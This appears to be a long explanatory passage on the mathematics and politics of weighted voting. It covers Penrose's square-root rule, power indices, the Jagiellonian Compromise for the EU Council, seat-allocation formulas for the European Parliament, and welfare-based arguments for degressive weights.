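Quadratic voting differs from Penrose's scheme, although *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the same. Quadratic voting takes the square root of the credits one person spends on an issue, not of a group's population, and its rationale is that people should give up more credits to press their preferences more strongly.

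### What the derivation assumes

The square-root rule depends on each delegate casting all of the group's votes as a bloc. If delegates could split their votes in the same proportions as their members, weights proportional to group size would reproduce the popular vote exactly. Penrose also assumes that delegates always follow their group's majority, that each question has only two answers, that nobody abstains, and that the members of each group vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no.

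The chance of a tie depends heavily on each voter being equally likely to vote yes or no. If a million people vote by tossing fair coins, a given voter decides the result about once in 1,250 votes. If each person instead votes yes with 51 per cent probability, the chance falls to about one in 10⁹⁰.

Kirsch defends the even odds by treating the proposals, rather than the voters, as random. People vote according to their beliefs, but any proposal that might reach the council is as likely as its opposite, and anyone who supports one will reject the other. Each voter therefore says yes half of the time. This is a sensible assumption for a rule that will apply to many unknown questions. But the odds are even only on average across all proposals, and as Kirsch points out, the assumption does not make voters independent. People who read the same newspaper may still react alike to most proposals.

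In response to the complaint that real elections look nothing like coin tosses, Kurth argues that voting weights should reflect people's freedom to vote either way, however they have voted in the past. If past results determined the weights, people could change their future influence by voting differently, and old results might be a poor guide to the current electorate. Kurth also notes that elections had changed the government of every EU country at least once in the ten years before 2007, so close results may be more common in Europe than in large American states.

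This is a good argument against setting weights from past elections, but a weaker one for the coin-toss model. That model assumes each person has an even chance of voting yes, whatever the others do, which goes further than saying we don't know how they will vote.

### The gap between weight and power

Even if all the assumptions hold, the derivation only determines how much power each delegate should have. It does not follow that a delegate with twice the weight has twice the power. With square-root weights, the four delegates have 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes, and a simple majority needs more than 9 of the 18. Eight combinations win:

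- A with B, A with C, or A with D
- A with B and C, A with B and D, or A with C and D
- B, C and D without A
- all four together.

A is pivotal in the six combinations that pair it with one or two others. B is pivotal only when it joins A alone or when it joins C and D, and the same pattern holds for C and D. Of the 12 pivotal positions, A has six, or 50 per cent, and each of the others has two, or 16.7 per cent. D has half of B's weight but the same power, because D's two votes are enough to change the outcome wherever B's four would be.

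This measure is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Penrose devised it in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, give a short way to calculate it:

pivotal positions = 2 × (winning combinations that include the delegate) − (all winning combinations)

A belongs to seven of the eight winning combinations, which gives 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. The other three delegates can vote in eight ways, so A decides the outcome in six cases out of eight. Penrose also showed that a delegate's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the share of cases that the delegate decides. A therefore wins 87.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 62.5 per cent, while a delegate with no power would still win half of the time.

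Combining both stages shows how much influence each person has:

| | One member decides the group's vote | The delegate decides the outcome | One member decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 75% | 1 in 13,000 |
| B or C | 1 in 5,000 | 25% | 1 in 20,000 |
| D | 1 in 2,500 | 25% | 1 in 10,000 |

So square-root weights do not give everyone equal influence in this small council, where a member of D has twice as much as a member of B.

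A group can gain votes and still lose power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe a parliament of 100 members in which one party has 20 seats and a sixth of the power. When a rival party breaks up, 6 of its members join this party, giving it 26 seats, and 12 join the largest party, which grows from 42 seats to 54. The largest party can now pass anything alone, so the party with 26 seats has no power.

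Better weights cannot always close the gap. Zhang and colleagues study votes on blockchains, where voting weight usually depends on how much of a digital currency a person holds. They proved that no rule for turning holdings into weights, with any fixed quota, makes power proportional to holdings in every case. Power comes in steps because a voter is pivotal in a whole number of combinations. In a vote of five people, anyone with any power decides the result in at least one of the 16 ways the other four can vote. A very small holder therefore has either at least that much power, which can be too much, or none.

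### How the Jagiellonian Compromise sets the quota

The quota also changes the distribution of power. With the same weights of 8, 4, 4 and 2, the four delegates' power depends on the quota as follows:

| Votes needed, out of 18 | Winning combinations | Share of power: A / B / C / D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 / 16.7 / 16.7 / 16.7 |
| 11 or 12 | 6 | 60 / 20 / 20 / 0 |
| 13 or 14 | 4 | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 |
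| 15 or 16 | 2 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 / 0 |
| 17 or 18 | 1 | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |

Equal influence for every person would require shares of 44.4, 22.2, 22.2 and 11.1 per cent, and no quota produces them. A quota of 13 or 14 votes comes slightly closer than a simple majority. It has the same four winning combinations as the double majority, so with only four groups the two schemes can be the same rule.

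A larger council has many more possible combinations of members, so power can match weight much more closely. Słomczyński and Życzkowski used this fact to design a voting system for the EU Council that combines square-root weights with a quota, set at 62 per cent for the 25 member states of 2004. Polish journalists named the system the Jagiellonian Compromise, after the university in Kraków where both men worked.

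To choose a quota that would make each country's power match its weight, Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated the ratio of power to weight at different quotas. Under a simple majority, the largest countries have slightly more power than their weights suggest. Raising the quota moves power towards the small countries, and if every country must agree, all have the same power. At a quota of about 62 per cent, every country's ratio was very close to 1. Germany had 10.37 per cent of the weight and 10.36 per cent of the power, and Malta had 0.72 per cent of each.

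The reason lies in how the other countries' votes add up. A country with weight w is pivotal when the others' yes votes lead their no votes by an amount within w of the lead that the rule requires. In a council with many members, this lead roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve is nearly straight around the required lead, each country's chance of being pivotal is nearly proportional to its weight. A bell curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre. With square-root weights, the standard deviation is about the square root of the total population, because squaring each weight gives back a population. The required lead translates into this quota:

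quota = ½ × (1 + √(total population) / (sum of the square roots of the populations))

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* gives an optimal quota of 62.2 per cent for the 25 countries and 61.6 per cent for the 27 that belonged to the EU in 2010. It also proposes a quota that depends only on the number of members, M, so that it doesn't have to be recalculated whenever populations change. This quota, ½ + 1/√(πM), is an average over imaginary unions of M members with random populations, and is about 60.9 per cent for 27 members.

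These formulas are unreliable for small councils. For the four groups, the exact-population formula gives a quota of 77.8 per cent, or 14 votes of 18. D has 20 per cent of the power if 14 votes are enough to pass a proposal, but none if more are needed. Rounding the weights can matter just as much. In one of Kurth's four-country examples, rounding from four decimal places to three moved the best quota from about 55 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent, and doubled the remaining mismatch between weight and power. In another, with nearly the same populations, the same rounding halved the mismatch.

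### Is the exact quota worth having?

Grimmett accepts that the quota works well in numerical tests, but doubts that there is a special reason to consider it the right one. Nobody has proved that the bell-curve approximation is accurate enough for a council of 27. It gives Germany a 20.5 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, close to the true figure of 21.1 per cent, but the best general theorem on the size of the error guarantees only that this chance is below about 54 per cent.

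Grimmett's more practical objection is that the exact quota improves very little on a simple majority. Grimmett calculated every country's power under both rules, using square-root weights and population figures for the 27 member states without the United Kingdom. With a simple majority, each country's share of the power is between 2.4 per cent below and 4.5 per cent above its share of the weight. With the exact quota, the difference is at most 0.3 per cent. This gain in equality is small, and the higher quota reduces every country's chance of deciding the outcome by about two fifths. Germany's chance falls from 35.7 to 21.1 per cent and Malta's from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent.

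The margin argument also favours a simple majority, because at that quota square-root weights best protect people from decisions that most voters oppose. Politicians may still want a higher quota because they think the Council should seek broad agreement. That motive is reasonable, but it is unrelated to making power match weight, and it supports a range of quotas rather than 62 per cent specifically.

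### Poland's campaign for the square root

Słomczyński and Życzkowski offered their system as a compromise between two rules. The Treaty of Nice, agreed in 2000, gave Germany 29 votes in the Council and Poland 27, although Germany had more than twice as many people. The draft European constitution of 2003 proposed a double majority of half the member states and 60 per cent of the population. Życzkowski and Słomczyński compared the three systems for 25 members:

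| | Treaty of Nice | Draft constitution | Jagiellonian Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's share of power | 8.56% | 13.36% | 10.36% |
| Poland's share of power | 8.12% | 6.74% | 7.06% |
| Netherlands' share of power | 4.23% | 3.65% | 4.59% |
| Malta's share of power | 1.00% | 1.64% | 0.72% |
| Combinations that can pass a proposal | 3.6% | 22.5% | 16.6% |

The double majority gave more power to the largest countries through the population test and to the smallest through the count of states, at the expense of those in between. The square root was a compromise for Germany and Poland, but it would have given Malta less power than either alternative, and the Netherlands more.

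The idea had already come up in a Swedish proposal in 2000. Agence Europe's *eu/igc/council majority* (2004) reported that nine mathematicians from six countries wrote to European leaders in 2004 to recommend it. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) reports that about 50 scientists supported the open letter. The leaders nevertheless agreed on a double majority in June 2004. *QM rule adopted June 2004* calculates that, by the square-root standard, the double majority would have given Malta 138.5 per cent too much power and Greece 17.4 per cent too little.

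After French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, governments began to negotiate a replacement. Poland's previous government had accepted the double majority as part of a package. Elcano Royal Institute's *Poland and voting in the Council* explains that the new government thought every country could now challenge the parts it disliked, and proposed the square root as one alternative. By June 2007, prime minister Jarosław Kaczyński had said that Poland was willing "to die" for the square root, according to The Irish Times' *Poland may block treaty talks over voting reform*. Poland threatened to veto the double majority. DW's *Petulant Poles* describes the government's anger that German chancellor Angela Merkel had kept its alternative off the summit agenda.

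The commentary *Commentaar* argued that the square root was unnecessary because the double majority already helped smaller states by giving each of them one vote. But that vote helps the smallest states most and does little for a country of Poland's size, as the comparison of the three systems shows. Poland's commitment to the principle was also limited. EUobserver's *Polen* reports that Polish officials were already calling the square root negotiable on 19 June, just before the summit.

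Poland gave up the square root after 36 hours of talks, Rettman reported in *Poolse tweeling beschuldigd van slechte smaak in Brussel*. In return, it kept the Nice rules in force until 2014 and available under certain conditions until 2017. Those rules gave Poland more power than the square root would have. In July 2008, Scientists for a democratic Europe (2008) again appealed to the governments to take account of research on voting power, but the governments kept the double majority.

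## Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament

The governments that rejected the square root for the Council had already accepted degressive proportionality, a looser rule of the same kind, for the European Parliament. The treaty does not specify how strongly the Parliament's seats should favour small countries. Penrose's argument cannot be used to decide this, because it assumes that each country votes as a bloc, and members of the Parliament vote individually.

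### The limits and the test

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union gives each member state between six and 96 seats. The Parliament can have at most 751 members, including its president. Within these limits, the seats must be "degressively proportional", a term the treaty does not define.

The European Council (2023), where the member states' leaders meet, used a definition dating from 2013 when it fixed the present total of 720 seats. Let p be a country's population and s the number of seats due to it before rounding. Whenever country 1 has more people than country 2, two things must hold:

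p₁ / s₁ > p₂ / s₂, and s₁ is at least as large as s₂

Under degressive proportionality, a larger country must have at least as many seats as a smaller one, and each of its members must represent more people. Weights proportional to population raised to any power between 0 and 1 meet both conditions.

The words "before rounding" matter because rounding to whole seats can break the rule that members from larger states represent more people. Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024), in *Power Compromise*, calculated an allocation in which Sweden is due 21.1 seats and Portugal, with slightly fewer people, 20.96. Their method rounds up, so Sweden gets 22 seats and Portugal 21. A Swedish member would then represent about 479,000 people and a Portuguese member about 497,000.

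But governments bargain in whole seats, so a negotiated allocation has no unrounded figures to test. The European Council's decisions do not list populations either, so, as Pukelsheim and Grimmett point out, nobody can check degressivity from the decisions alone. With the populations that the negotiators used in 2023, the present allocation passes the test even in whole seats. It fails with the slightly later figures that Müller uses, by which a Spanish member represents about 787,900 people and an Italian member 785,400, although Italy has nearly 12 million more inhabitants.

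The test also rules out very little. Ramírez González (2024), in *A mathematical formula for determining the EP composition*, imagines Poland asking for eight more seats, which would give it 61, the same as Spain, even though Spain has almost ten million more people. The request would still pass the test, because each Polish member would represent about 617,000 people, more than the 577,000 represented by each member from Romania, the next most populous country.

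### Why small countries get extra seats

Parliament gave two reasons for the rule in a 2007 resolution, which Müller quotes. One is plurality, which means each country should have enough members to represent its main political opinions, especially those of the majority and the opposition. The other is solidarity, "whereby the more populous States agree to be under-represented" so that smaller ones can be represented better.

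The plurality argument is strong for the smallest countries. If the Parliament's 720 seats were exactly proportional to population, Malta would be entitled to 0.8 of a seat. A single member could not represent both its governing party and its opposition. With its six seats, any party that wins more than a seventh of the vote is sure of a seat under the usual proportional methods. Müller adds that Europeans mostly follow politics through national media and parties, so people in a country whose main parties are missing from the Parliament lose touch with what happens there.

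This reasoning justifies a minimum number of seats, but much less of the advantage that middle-sized countries have. Austria, which ranks 14th of the 27 by population, would have about 14 seats under exact proportionality, enough for all its main parties, but it has 20. The case for the other six has to rest on solidarity, which is a weaker reason because it describes what the large states agreed to without showing that their citizens owed it to anyone. Economists have also defended degressive weights on welfare grounds, which would not depend on such an agreement.

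### Three formulas

In January 2011 Parliament's constitutional affairs committee convened a group of experts in Cambridge to find a formula. The group included Słomczyński and Życzkowski, the inventors of the Jagiellonian Compromise, as well as Grimmett, Pukelsheim and Ramírez González. Its unanimous recommendation, the Cambridge Compromise, starts with a base share for every country and divides the rest by population. With the official population figures for 2023 and 720 seats, it works out as:

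seats = 5 + population / 754,000, rounded up, with a cap of 96

Malta's 520,971 people add 0.7 of a seat to its base of five, for a total of 5.7, which rounds up to six. Austria's 8,967,500 people add 11.9 seats to its five, so it gets 17. Germany's 83.2 million people would bring it to 116 seats, but the cap limits it to 96.

Pukelsheim and Grimmett now prefer a variant that they call the Power Compromise. It raises each population to a power before dividing:

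seats = 4 + population^0.8095 / 28,321, rounded up

They choose the three numbers in this formula so that Germany gets 96 seats, Malta gets six and the total is 720. Any exponent from 0.8095 to about 0.8175 would work, and they take the lowest because it is the most degressive. Germany is then due 95.04 seats, Austria 18.9996 and Malta 5.5, which round up to 96, 19 and 6. Fewer than a thousand extra residents would have given Austria a twentieth seat, taken from Slovakia.

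The exponent therefore depends on how much the formula must be adjusted to keep the largest country within the cap, not on a judgment about how much an extra million people should count. In *The Composition of the European Parliament*, Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to 751 seats and 28 countries, including the United Kingdom, and had to lower the exponent only to 0.93. If Germany had had five million fewer people, the exponent would have been 1 and the two compromises would have given identical results.

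Müller proposes the square root with a floor. Each country gets seats in proportion to the square root of its population, any country with fewer than six moves up to six, and the others give up seats proportionately. In a Parliament of 720, Malta would be due 5.7 seats and so gets six. The other 26 countries share the remaining 714:

seats = 714 × √population / (sum of the 26 countries' square roots)

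That sum is about 90,500. Germany's square root is 9,122 and Austria's is 2,995, which gives them 72 and 24 seats after rounding to the nearest whole number. Müller's own plan has fewer national seats, 676, because it sets aside another 75 for candidates elected across the whole Union.

| | Present seats | Exactly proportional | Cambridge Compromise | Power Compromise | Square root with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
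| Germany | 96 | 133.9 | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| France | 81 | 109.1 | 95 | 82 | 65 |
| Austria | 20 | 14.4 | 17 | 19 | 24 |
| Malta | 6 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Seats that change country | – | 109 | 33 | 7 | 67 |

The Cambridge Compromise moves 33 seats, and nearly all the gains go to four countries. France gains 14, Italy nine, Spain seven and Poland two. Eighteen countries lose one to three seats each. Because of the cap, Germany gets only one more seat than France although it has 15 million more people, so each German member represents about 867,000 people and each French member 714,000.

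The Cambridge group knew that middle-sized countries would lose seats under its formula. Grimmett and colleagues recommended adopting it together with the Jagiellonian Compromise, a voting rule that would have given those countries more power in the Council. In *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament*, a draft report for the constitutional affairs committee, Collado Jiménez and Nienaß (2024) regret that governments never pursued the Jagiellonian Compromise. Changing the Council's voting rule would have needed a new treaty.

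The Power Compromise moves only seven seats, which makes it much easier to get accepted. But closeness to the present allocation is not evidence of fairness, because that allocation came from bargaining. The formula also has an extra adjustable parameter, which its designers set so that Germany would just reach the 96 seats it already holds.

Ramírez González matches the bargain differently, by mixing three rules. Ten per cent of the seats are divided equally among countries, 50 per cent by population and 40 per cent by the square root of population. Austria receives 2.7, 7.2 and 9.5 seats from the three parts, for a total that rounds to 19. Eight seats would move to a different country, and no country would lose more than one. The same mixture gives results close to the seats agreed for every election since 2004.

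The mixture also makes the conflict of interests easy to see, because the smallest countries gain from equal seats, the largest from proportional seats and those in between from square-root seats. Ramírez González calls the choice of percentages a political decision, and suggests 8, 46 and 46 per cent as an alternative that is better for middle-sized countries. Most countries that benefited would gain only one seat.

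### What the exponent leaves out

Germany has 160 times as many people as Malta and 16 times as many seats. The exponent that links the two ratios is:

log 16 / log 160 ≈ 0.55

The Parliament looks close to a square-root system if one compares only the largest country, Germany, with the smallest, Malta. The Power Compromise gives both countries exactly their current seats with an exponent of 0.8095 rather than 0.5, because it also gives every country four base seats. Raising the populations to the power 0.8095 reduces the ratio between Germany and Malta from 160 to about 61. Adding the base seats reduces it to about 17, and rounding the seat numbers up reduces it to 16.

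A base share has most effect on the smallest groups, so no single exponent describes the whole range. Between Germany and Austria the present seats correspond to an exponent of 0.70, and between Austria and Malta to one of 0.42. In the Cambridge Compromise, the exponent at a given size is the fraction of a country's seats that comes from its population and not from the base:

exponent at a given size = (population / 754,000) / (5 + population / 754,000)

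For Austria this ratio is 11.9 / 16.9, or about 0.70, so one per cent more people would bring it 0.7 per cent more seats before rounding. For Malta the ratio is only 0.12.

Pukelsheim and Grimmett explain the Cambridge Compromise as counting people twice, once as a body of citizens through their country's base seats and once as individuals through the remaining seats. They cannot explain their own Power Compromise in the same way. It converts Malta's 520,971 people into 42,439 "adjusted population units", which is about 8 per cent of its population, compared with about 3 per cent for Germany. They ask whether this means counting 8 per cent of the Maltese or 8 per cent of each Maltese person, and concede that the meaning of the units "remains obscure".

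This is a disadvantage compared with Penrose's weights, which represent the expected margin of a vote. An exponent of 0.8095 has no meaning beyond the seats it produces. Collado Jiménez and Nienaß want citizens to be able to understand whatever method Parliament adopts, and the Cambridge Compromise is easier to understand.

### Base shares, floors and caps among the four groups

The same tools work on weights. Suppose each of the four groups receives a base share of 5 points, and the remaining 80 points are divided in proportion to population. A gets 5 + 0.64 × 80 = 56.2, B and C get 17.8 each, and D gets 8.2. A floor of 10 points would instead raise D from its proportional 4 to 10 and divide the other 90 among A, B and C by population. A cap of 50 would hold A at 50 and divide the rest among the other three.

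| | Proportional | Base share of 5 | Floor of 10 | Cap of 50 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.0 | 56.2 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 44.4 |
| B and C, each | 16.0 | 17.8 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| D | 4.0 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.1 |

A floor helps only the smallest group, and here the added weight comes from B and C as well as A. A cap takes weight from the largest group and gives most of it to B and C. Neither passes the European Council's test by itself, because A and B have the same number of people per point under the floor, as do B and D under the cap. The base share passes for every pair of different-sized groups because it adds proportionately more to each smaller group.

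With a base share of 5 points, a member of D has 2.3 times the weight of a member of A, compared with four times under square-root weights. A still has more than half of the total weight. If delegates cast bloc votes and decided by simple majority, A would win every vote unless the base share were raised to about 9 points or more. In a parliament, A's deputies can split, so a smaller base share can affect the result.

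A larger base share does not reproduce the square-root weights. A base of about 12.5 points would bring A down to the same 44.4, but D would then have 14.5 instead of 11.1, and B and C would have 20.5 each instead of 22.2. The same trade-off between small and middle-sized members arises on a larger scale among European countries, which is why a middle-sized country such as Austria does better under Müller's formula than under either compromise.

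### Inequality and enlargement

The inequality that troubled the German constitutional court remains. Müller cites earlier research that placed the Parliament among the most unequal legislatures of any democracy.

Müller compared the formulas on three measures to see how they would work with new member countries. The first is the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality that would be 0 if every member of the Parliament represented the same number of people and rises with inequality. The second is the number of people per seat in the largest country divided by the number in the smallest. The third is the share of seats that would have to change country to make the allocation exactly proportional. A Union of 35 countries would include every candidate except Turkey, and a Union of 40 would add Turkey, Norway, Switzerland, Kosovo and Iceland.

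| | Gini coefficient | People per seat, largest country relative to smallest | Seats out of proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present seats | 27.4 | 9.7 | 15.3% |
| Cambridge Compromise, 27 members | 24.0 | 9.7 | 10.8% |
| Cambridge Compromise, 35 members | 27.2 | 10.0 | 16.9% |
| Cambridge Compromise, 40 members | 31.8 | 18.1 | 16.4% |
| Square root with floor, 27 members | 35.2 | 12.8 | 24.3% |
| Square root with floor, 35 members | 37.0 | 15.6 | 28.3% |
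| Square root with floor, 40 members | 39.3 | 25.8 | 27.1% |

For the present Union, the Cambridge Compromise is more equal than the negotiated seats, and the square root is less equal on every measure. Enlargement to 35 countries would eliminate most or all of the Cambridge Compromise's advantage, because most candidates are small and every new member gets at least six seats. Since the total cannot exceed 751, those seats have to come from larger countries. Müller opposes raising the cap, because a bigger Parliament would work less well, and lowering the six-seat minimum, because small countries' main parties would be left without seats.

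*Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026) examines what would happen if six Western Balkan countries joined at once. Based on the seats held by current members of similar size, the six would receive 62 seats in total, bringing the Parliament to 782. An accession treaty can suspend the limit on seats until the next election, as happened when Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007 and when Croatia joined in 2013. After that, the existing members would have to give up seats.

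In Subotić and Dimitrov's simulation of that bargain, Germany keeps 94 seats, France 78 and Poland 50, while the smallest countries lose no seats. The six newcomers get 59 seats between them and the Netherlands gets 29, although the newcomers' combined population, about 16.7 million, is slightly smaller than that of the Netherlands. Under a degressive rule, people divided among six states get far more seats than the same number of people in one state.

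### Equal votes through EU-wide lists

Müller's remedy would keep the unequal allocation of seats among countries but restore equality between the European parties, which are alliances of national parties. A European party that is strong in small countries currently wins more seats than its share of the European vote justifies. Under Müller's plan, voters would also choose among EU-wide lists of candidates, and the seats from these lists would correct the distortion.

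The calculation has four steps:

1. Each country fills its national seats as it does now.
2. After setting aside the seats of national parties that belong to no European party, officials divide all the remaining seats, national and EU-wide, among the European parties in proportion to their EU-wide votes.
3. They subtract the national seats that each European party has already won.
4. The party fills the difference from its EU-wide list.

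Müller illustrates this with a parliament of 180 national and 20 EU-wide seats. Party A wins 35 per cent of the vote and party B 33 per cent, but B wins 60 national seats to A's 56 because it is stronger in small countries. Unaffiliated parties hold 15 seats, so the European parties share the other 185. A is entitled to 65 of these and B to 61, so A gets nine EU-wide seats and B gets one, which leaves the party with more votes with more seats overall.

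The EU-wide lists that Parliament proposed in 2022 would not have this effect, because their 28 seats would be divided by vote share without regard to the national results. In Müller's example, that method would give A and B seven seats each and leave B ahead by 67 to 63. Correction also requires enough EU-wide seats. With only seven in the example, B would keep all 60 of its national seats, more than its entitlement, and A would finish with 59. Müller estimates that a Parliament of 751 would need between 75 and 100 EU-wide seats.

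Müller hopes for a political deal in which small countries accept many EU-wide seats and large countries accept square-root allocation of the rest. The deal makes sense if people mainly want their party to be strong. It offers less to people whose interests depend on their nationality, since Germans as a group would still have far fewer members per head than the Maltese. Unaffiliated national parties would get no correction. How well the plan restores equality therefore depends on whether Europeans divide by party or by country.

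### Negotiated seats and a deadline at the end of 2026

Neither Parliament nor the European Council has adopted any of these formulas. The European Council decides unanimously on a proposal from Parliament, so any government whose country would lose seats can block a change. Compared with the present allocation, the Cambridge Compromise would take seats from 18 countries, the Power Compromise from six, and the square root from five, including the three largest.

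The United Kingdom's departure postponed the problem. According to Subotić and Dimitrov, it freed 73 seats, of which 27 went to other countries and 46 went into a reserve. In 2023 the European Council gave 15 of the reserve seats to 12 countries, so no country lost any. Collado Jiménez and Nienaß warn that this cannot continue, because only 31 seats remain before the Parliament reaches its limit.

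In 2013 the European Council asked Parliament to propose a permanent system by the end of 2016, but Parliament missed the deadline. *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2018) describes how a year of committee work led to another seat allocation in February 2018 instead of a permanent system, and reviews four formulas that Parliament could have used. In June 2023 members again asked the constitutional affairs committee to work on a formula, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716 seat chamber for 2024 2029 legislature* reported. That September the European Council asked for an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method by the end of 2026 and, if possible, a new allocation based on up-to-date populations by the end of 2027.

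The committee came closest in January 2024, when Collado Jiménez and Nienaß drafted a decision for the European Council to adopt, with the word "placeholder" in place of the formula. According to Agence Europe, they wanted to settle the criteria first. Their draft favours combining base, proportional and square-root seats, as Ramírez González's formula does, but it gives no percentages. It would also have committed Parliament to withholding its consent from any allocation that departed from the formula, a serious threat because the European Council needs that consent.

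Members responded with 134 amendments, collected in the European Parliament's *Amendments 1* (2024). Parltrack's *2023/2104(INL) Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* lists no later steps, and the European elections followed in June. Verfassungsblog's *In Search of a Methodical Approach to Seat Apportionment in the European Parliament* (2024) argued that Parliament had so far failed in its duty to propose an allocation method.

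The new Parliament has repeated the aim without choosing a method. Sven Simon, who became chair of the constitutional affairs committee after the elections, said he wanted to reform the allocation of seats, according to EUobserver's *AFCO* (2024). The European Parliament's *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025), a resolution adopted in October, gives priority to finding a permanent mechanism but names no formula. It also calls for the Parliament's seats and the Council's voting rule to be considered together, as the Cambridge group's members had recommended. The committee's voting record up to 18 March 2026, in the European Parliament's *Votes*, shows no vote on a formula. Subotić and Dimitrov expect political bargaining to keep deciding how seats are allocated after enlargement.

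## The welfare case for giving small groups more than their share

Economists approach the choice of weights by working out which ones would bring the greatest total benefit to everyone.

### Weighting delegates by what their people stand to gain

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, judge a council by the sum of the benefits its decisions bring to the people it represents. When everyone cares equally, a country's gain from a proposal is the margin by which supporters outnumber opponents. But the council sees only a yes vote, which could come from a narrow majority or a huge one, so Barberà and Jackson use the average:

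weight = average net gain to a group's members when the council decides their delegate's way

If everyone cares equally, this is the average margin that Kirsch used to minimise the democracy deficit. The new rule also covers people who care to different degrees and gives more weight to a country with more at stake. A large country whose ruler ignores public opinion can get less weight than a small one whose delegate follows it.

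Barberà and Jackson give an example with three countries of one, one and three inhabitants. Each inhabitant is equally likely to want either of two options, and gains a point if their side wins or loses a point if it doesn't. Proportional weights let the largest country decide every vote, for an expected total of 1.5 points. But the majority in that country outnumbers the minority by only 1.5 people on average, so the weights that maximize the expected total are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two countries can then outvote the third, and the expected total rises to 1.75. The less popular option still wins in two of the 32 possible combinations of opinions, compared with six under proportional weights.

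How fast the weights should grow with population depends on how opinion divides within each country. Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of equal-sized blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and blocks form their opinions independently. If blocks are the same size in every country, each with 1 per cent of the total population, the four groups have 64, 16, 16 and 4 blocks. Their average margins are then 6.4, 3.1, 3.1 and 1.5 blocks, which are close to the square-root ratios. If every group instead has the same number of blocks, A's blocks are 16 times as large as D's, and the best weights are proportional to population.

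The Treaty of Nice's weights are close to the best weights for same-size blocks. With blocks of a million people, the model accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in those weights, compared with 81 per cent for population alone. The population test in the European constitution would be right if every country had the same number of blocks. Barberà and Jackson think that small countries have fewer blocks than large ones but more than one each, which suggests weights between those of the two treaties. Their comparison shows which assumption about blocks would justify each treaty, but it is not evidence for either assumption.

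They derive the quota separately, from how much an unwanted change hurts compared with how much a wanted one helps. A simple majority is best if the two are equal, and a two-thirds quota is best if the harm is twice as large. Nice's quota of 73.9 per cent would be right if unwanted changes did nearly three times as much harm as wanted changes did good.

Weights that maximise total benefit can still leave some people with no influence. In another of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three countries have one, one and seven blocks of the same size. The best weights are 1, 1 and about 2.2, so the largest country decides every vote and the others get their way only when they agree with it.

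### When each further success is worth less

In that calculation, a win is worth as much to someone who always wins as to someone who rarely does. Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Apportionment*, drop this assumption. They give each person a success rate f, the share of decisions that match what the person wants. Everyone attaches the same value v(f) to a given success rate, and each increase in f adds less value than the one before. The best voting rule is the one that produces the highest total value across the population.

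On each question, every country leans towards yes or no with even odds, independently of the others. Each citizen shares the country's leaning with the same probability, which can be anything above one half. Koriyama and colleagues prove that the best rule is a weighted vote with a simple majority and these weights:

weight of a group = population × v′(f)

Here v′(f) is how much one member gains from a slight increase in the group's present success rate. Under the best rule, members of a larger group succeed at least as often as members of a smaller one. A further success is therefore worth no more to them than to members of the smaller group, so the larger group gets no more weight per member. This makes the weights degressively proportional. If v is a straight line, a further success is worth the same to everyone and the weights are proportional. If only the worst-off person counts, all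 groups get equal weights.

De Mouzon and colleagues also assumed diminishing value when they defended proportional shares of a budget. The conclusions differ because a council can divide money so that everyone gets the same amount, but a yes-or-no decision gives one side everything it wanted and the other nothing.

### Success rates among the four groups

Suppose that each of the four groups votes as a bloc and is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. With proportional weights, A's members succeed every time and everyone else succeeds half the time. Square-root weights change the outcome only when B, C and D all oppose A, which happens in one vote out of eight. This lowers A's success rate to 87.5 per cent and raises the others' to 62.5 per cent, the same rates already calculated from Penrose's formula. Equal group weights give everyone a success rate of 68.75 per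 cent.

If square-root weights replace proportional ones, 64 per cent of the people therefore lose 12.5 points each and the other 36 per cent gain 12.5 points each. Total value rises only if each person's gain is worth more than about 1.8 (64/36) times each person's loss. If v(f) = f, the gain and the loss are worth the same, and proportional weights are clearly better. If v(f) = log f, the gain is worth 1.67 times as much as the loss, so proportional weights are narrowly better. If v(f) = −1/f, the gain is worth 2.8 times as much, and square-root weights are better.

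The next table converts each total into the success rate that would be equally good if everyone had it.

| Value of a success rate f | Proportional weights | Square-root weights | Equal group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 82.0% | 78.5% | 68.8% |
| log f | 77.9% | 77.5% | 68.8% |
| −1/f | 73.5% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| Only the worst-off count | 50.0% | 62.5% | 68.8% |

With log f, a lottery would be slightly better than any of these rules. When B, C and D unite against A, the lottery should give them a 32 per cent chance of winning, which makes A's success rate 96 per cent and each of the others' 54 per cent. This is consistent with the theorem, because at those rates A's weight equals the combined weight of the other three, and a lottery can break the tie.

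With −1/f, no rule does better than the one that square-root weights produce, but the theorem gives different weights for that same rule: 47.6 per cent for A, 23.3 per cent each for B and C, and 5.8 per cent for D. Only A's weight is below its share of the population. B, C and D succeed equally often, so their weights stay proportional to their populations, and D gets a quarter of B's weight.

The result also depends on the groups choosing independently. If B, C and D always agree, they decide everything under square-root weights, and A succeeds only half the time. Proportional weights are then better even with −1/f. Koriyama and colleagues acknowledge this and say that countries that always agree should count as one large country.

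### The best weights for the European Union

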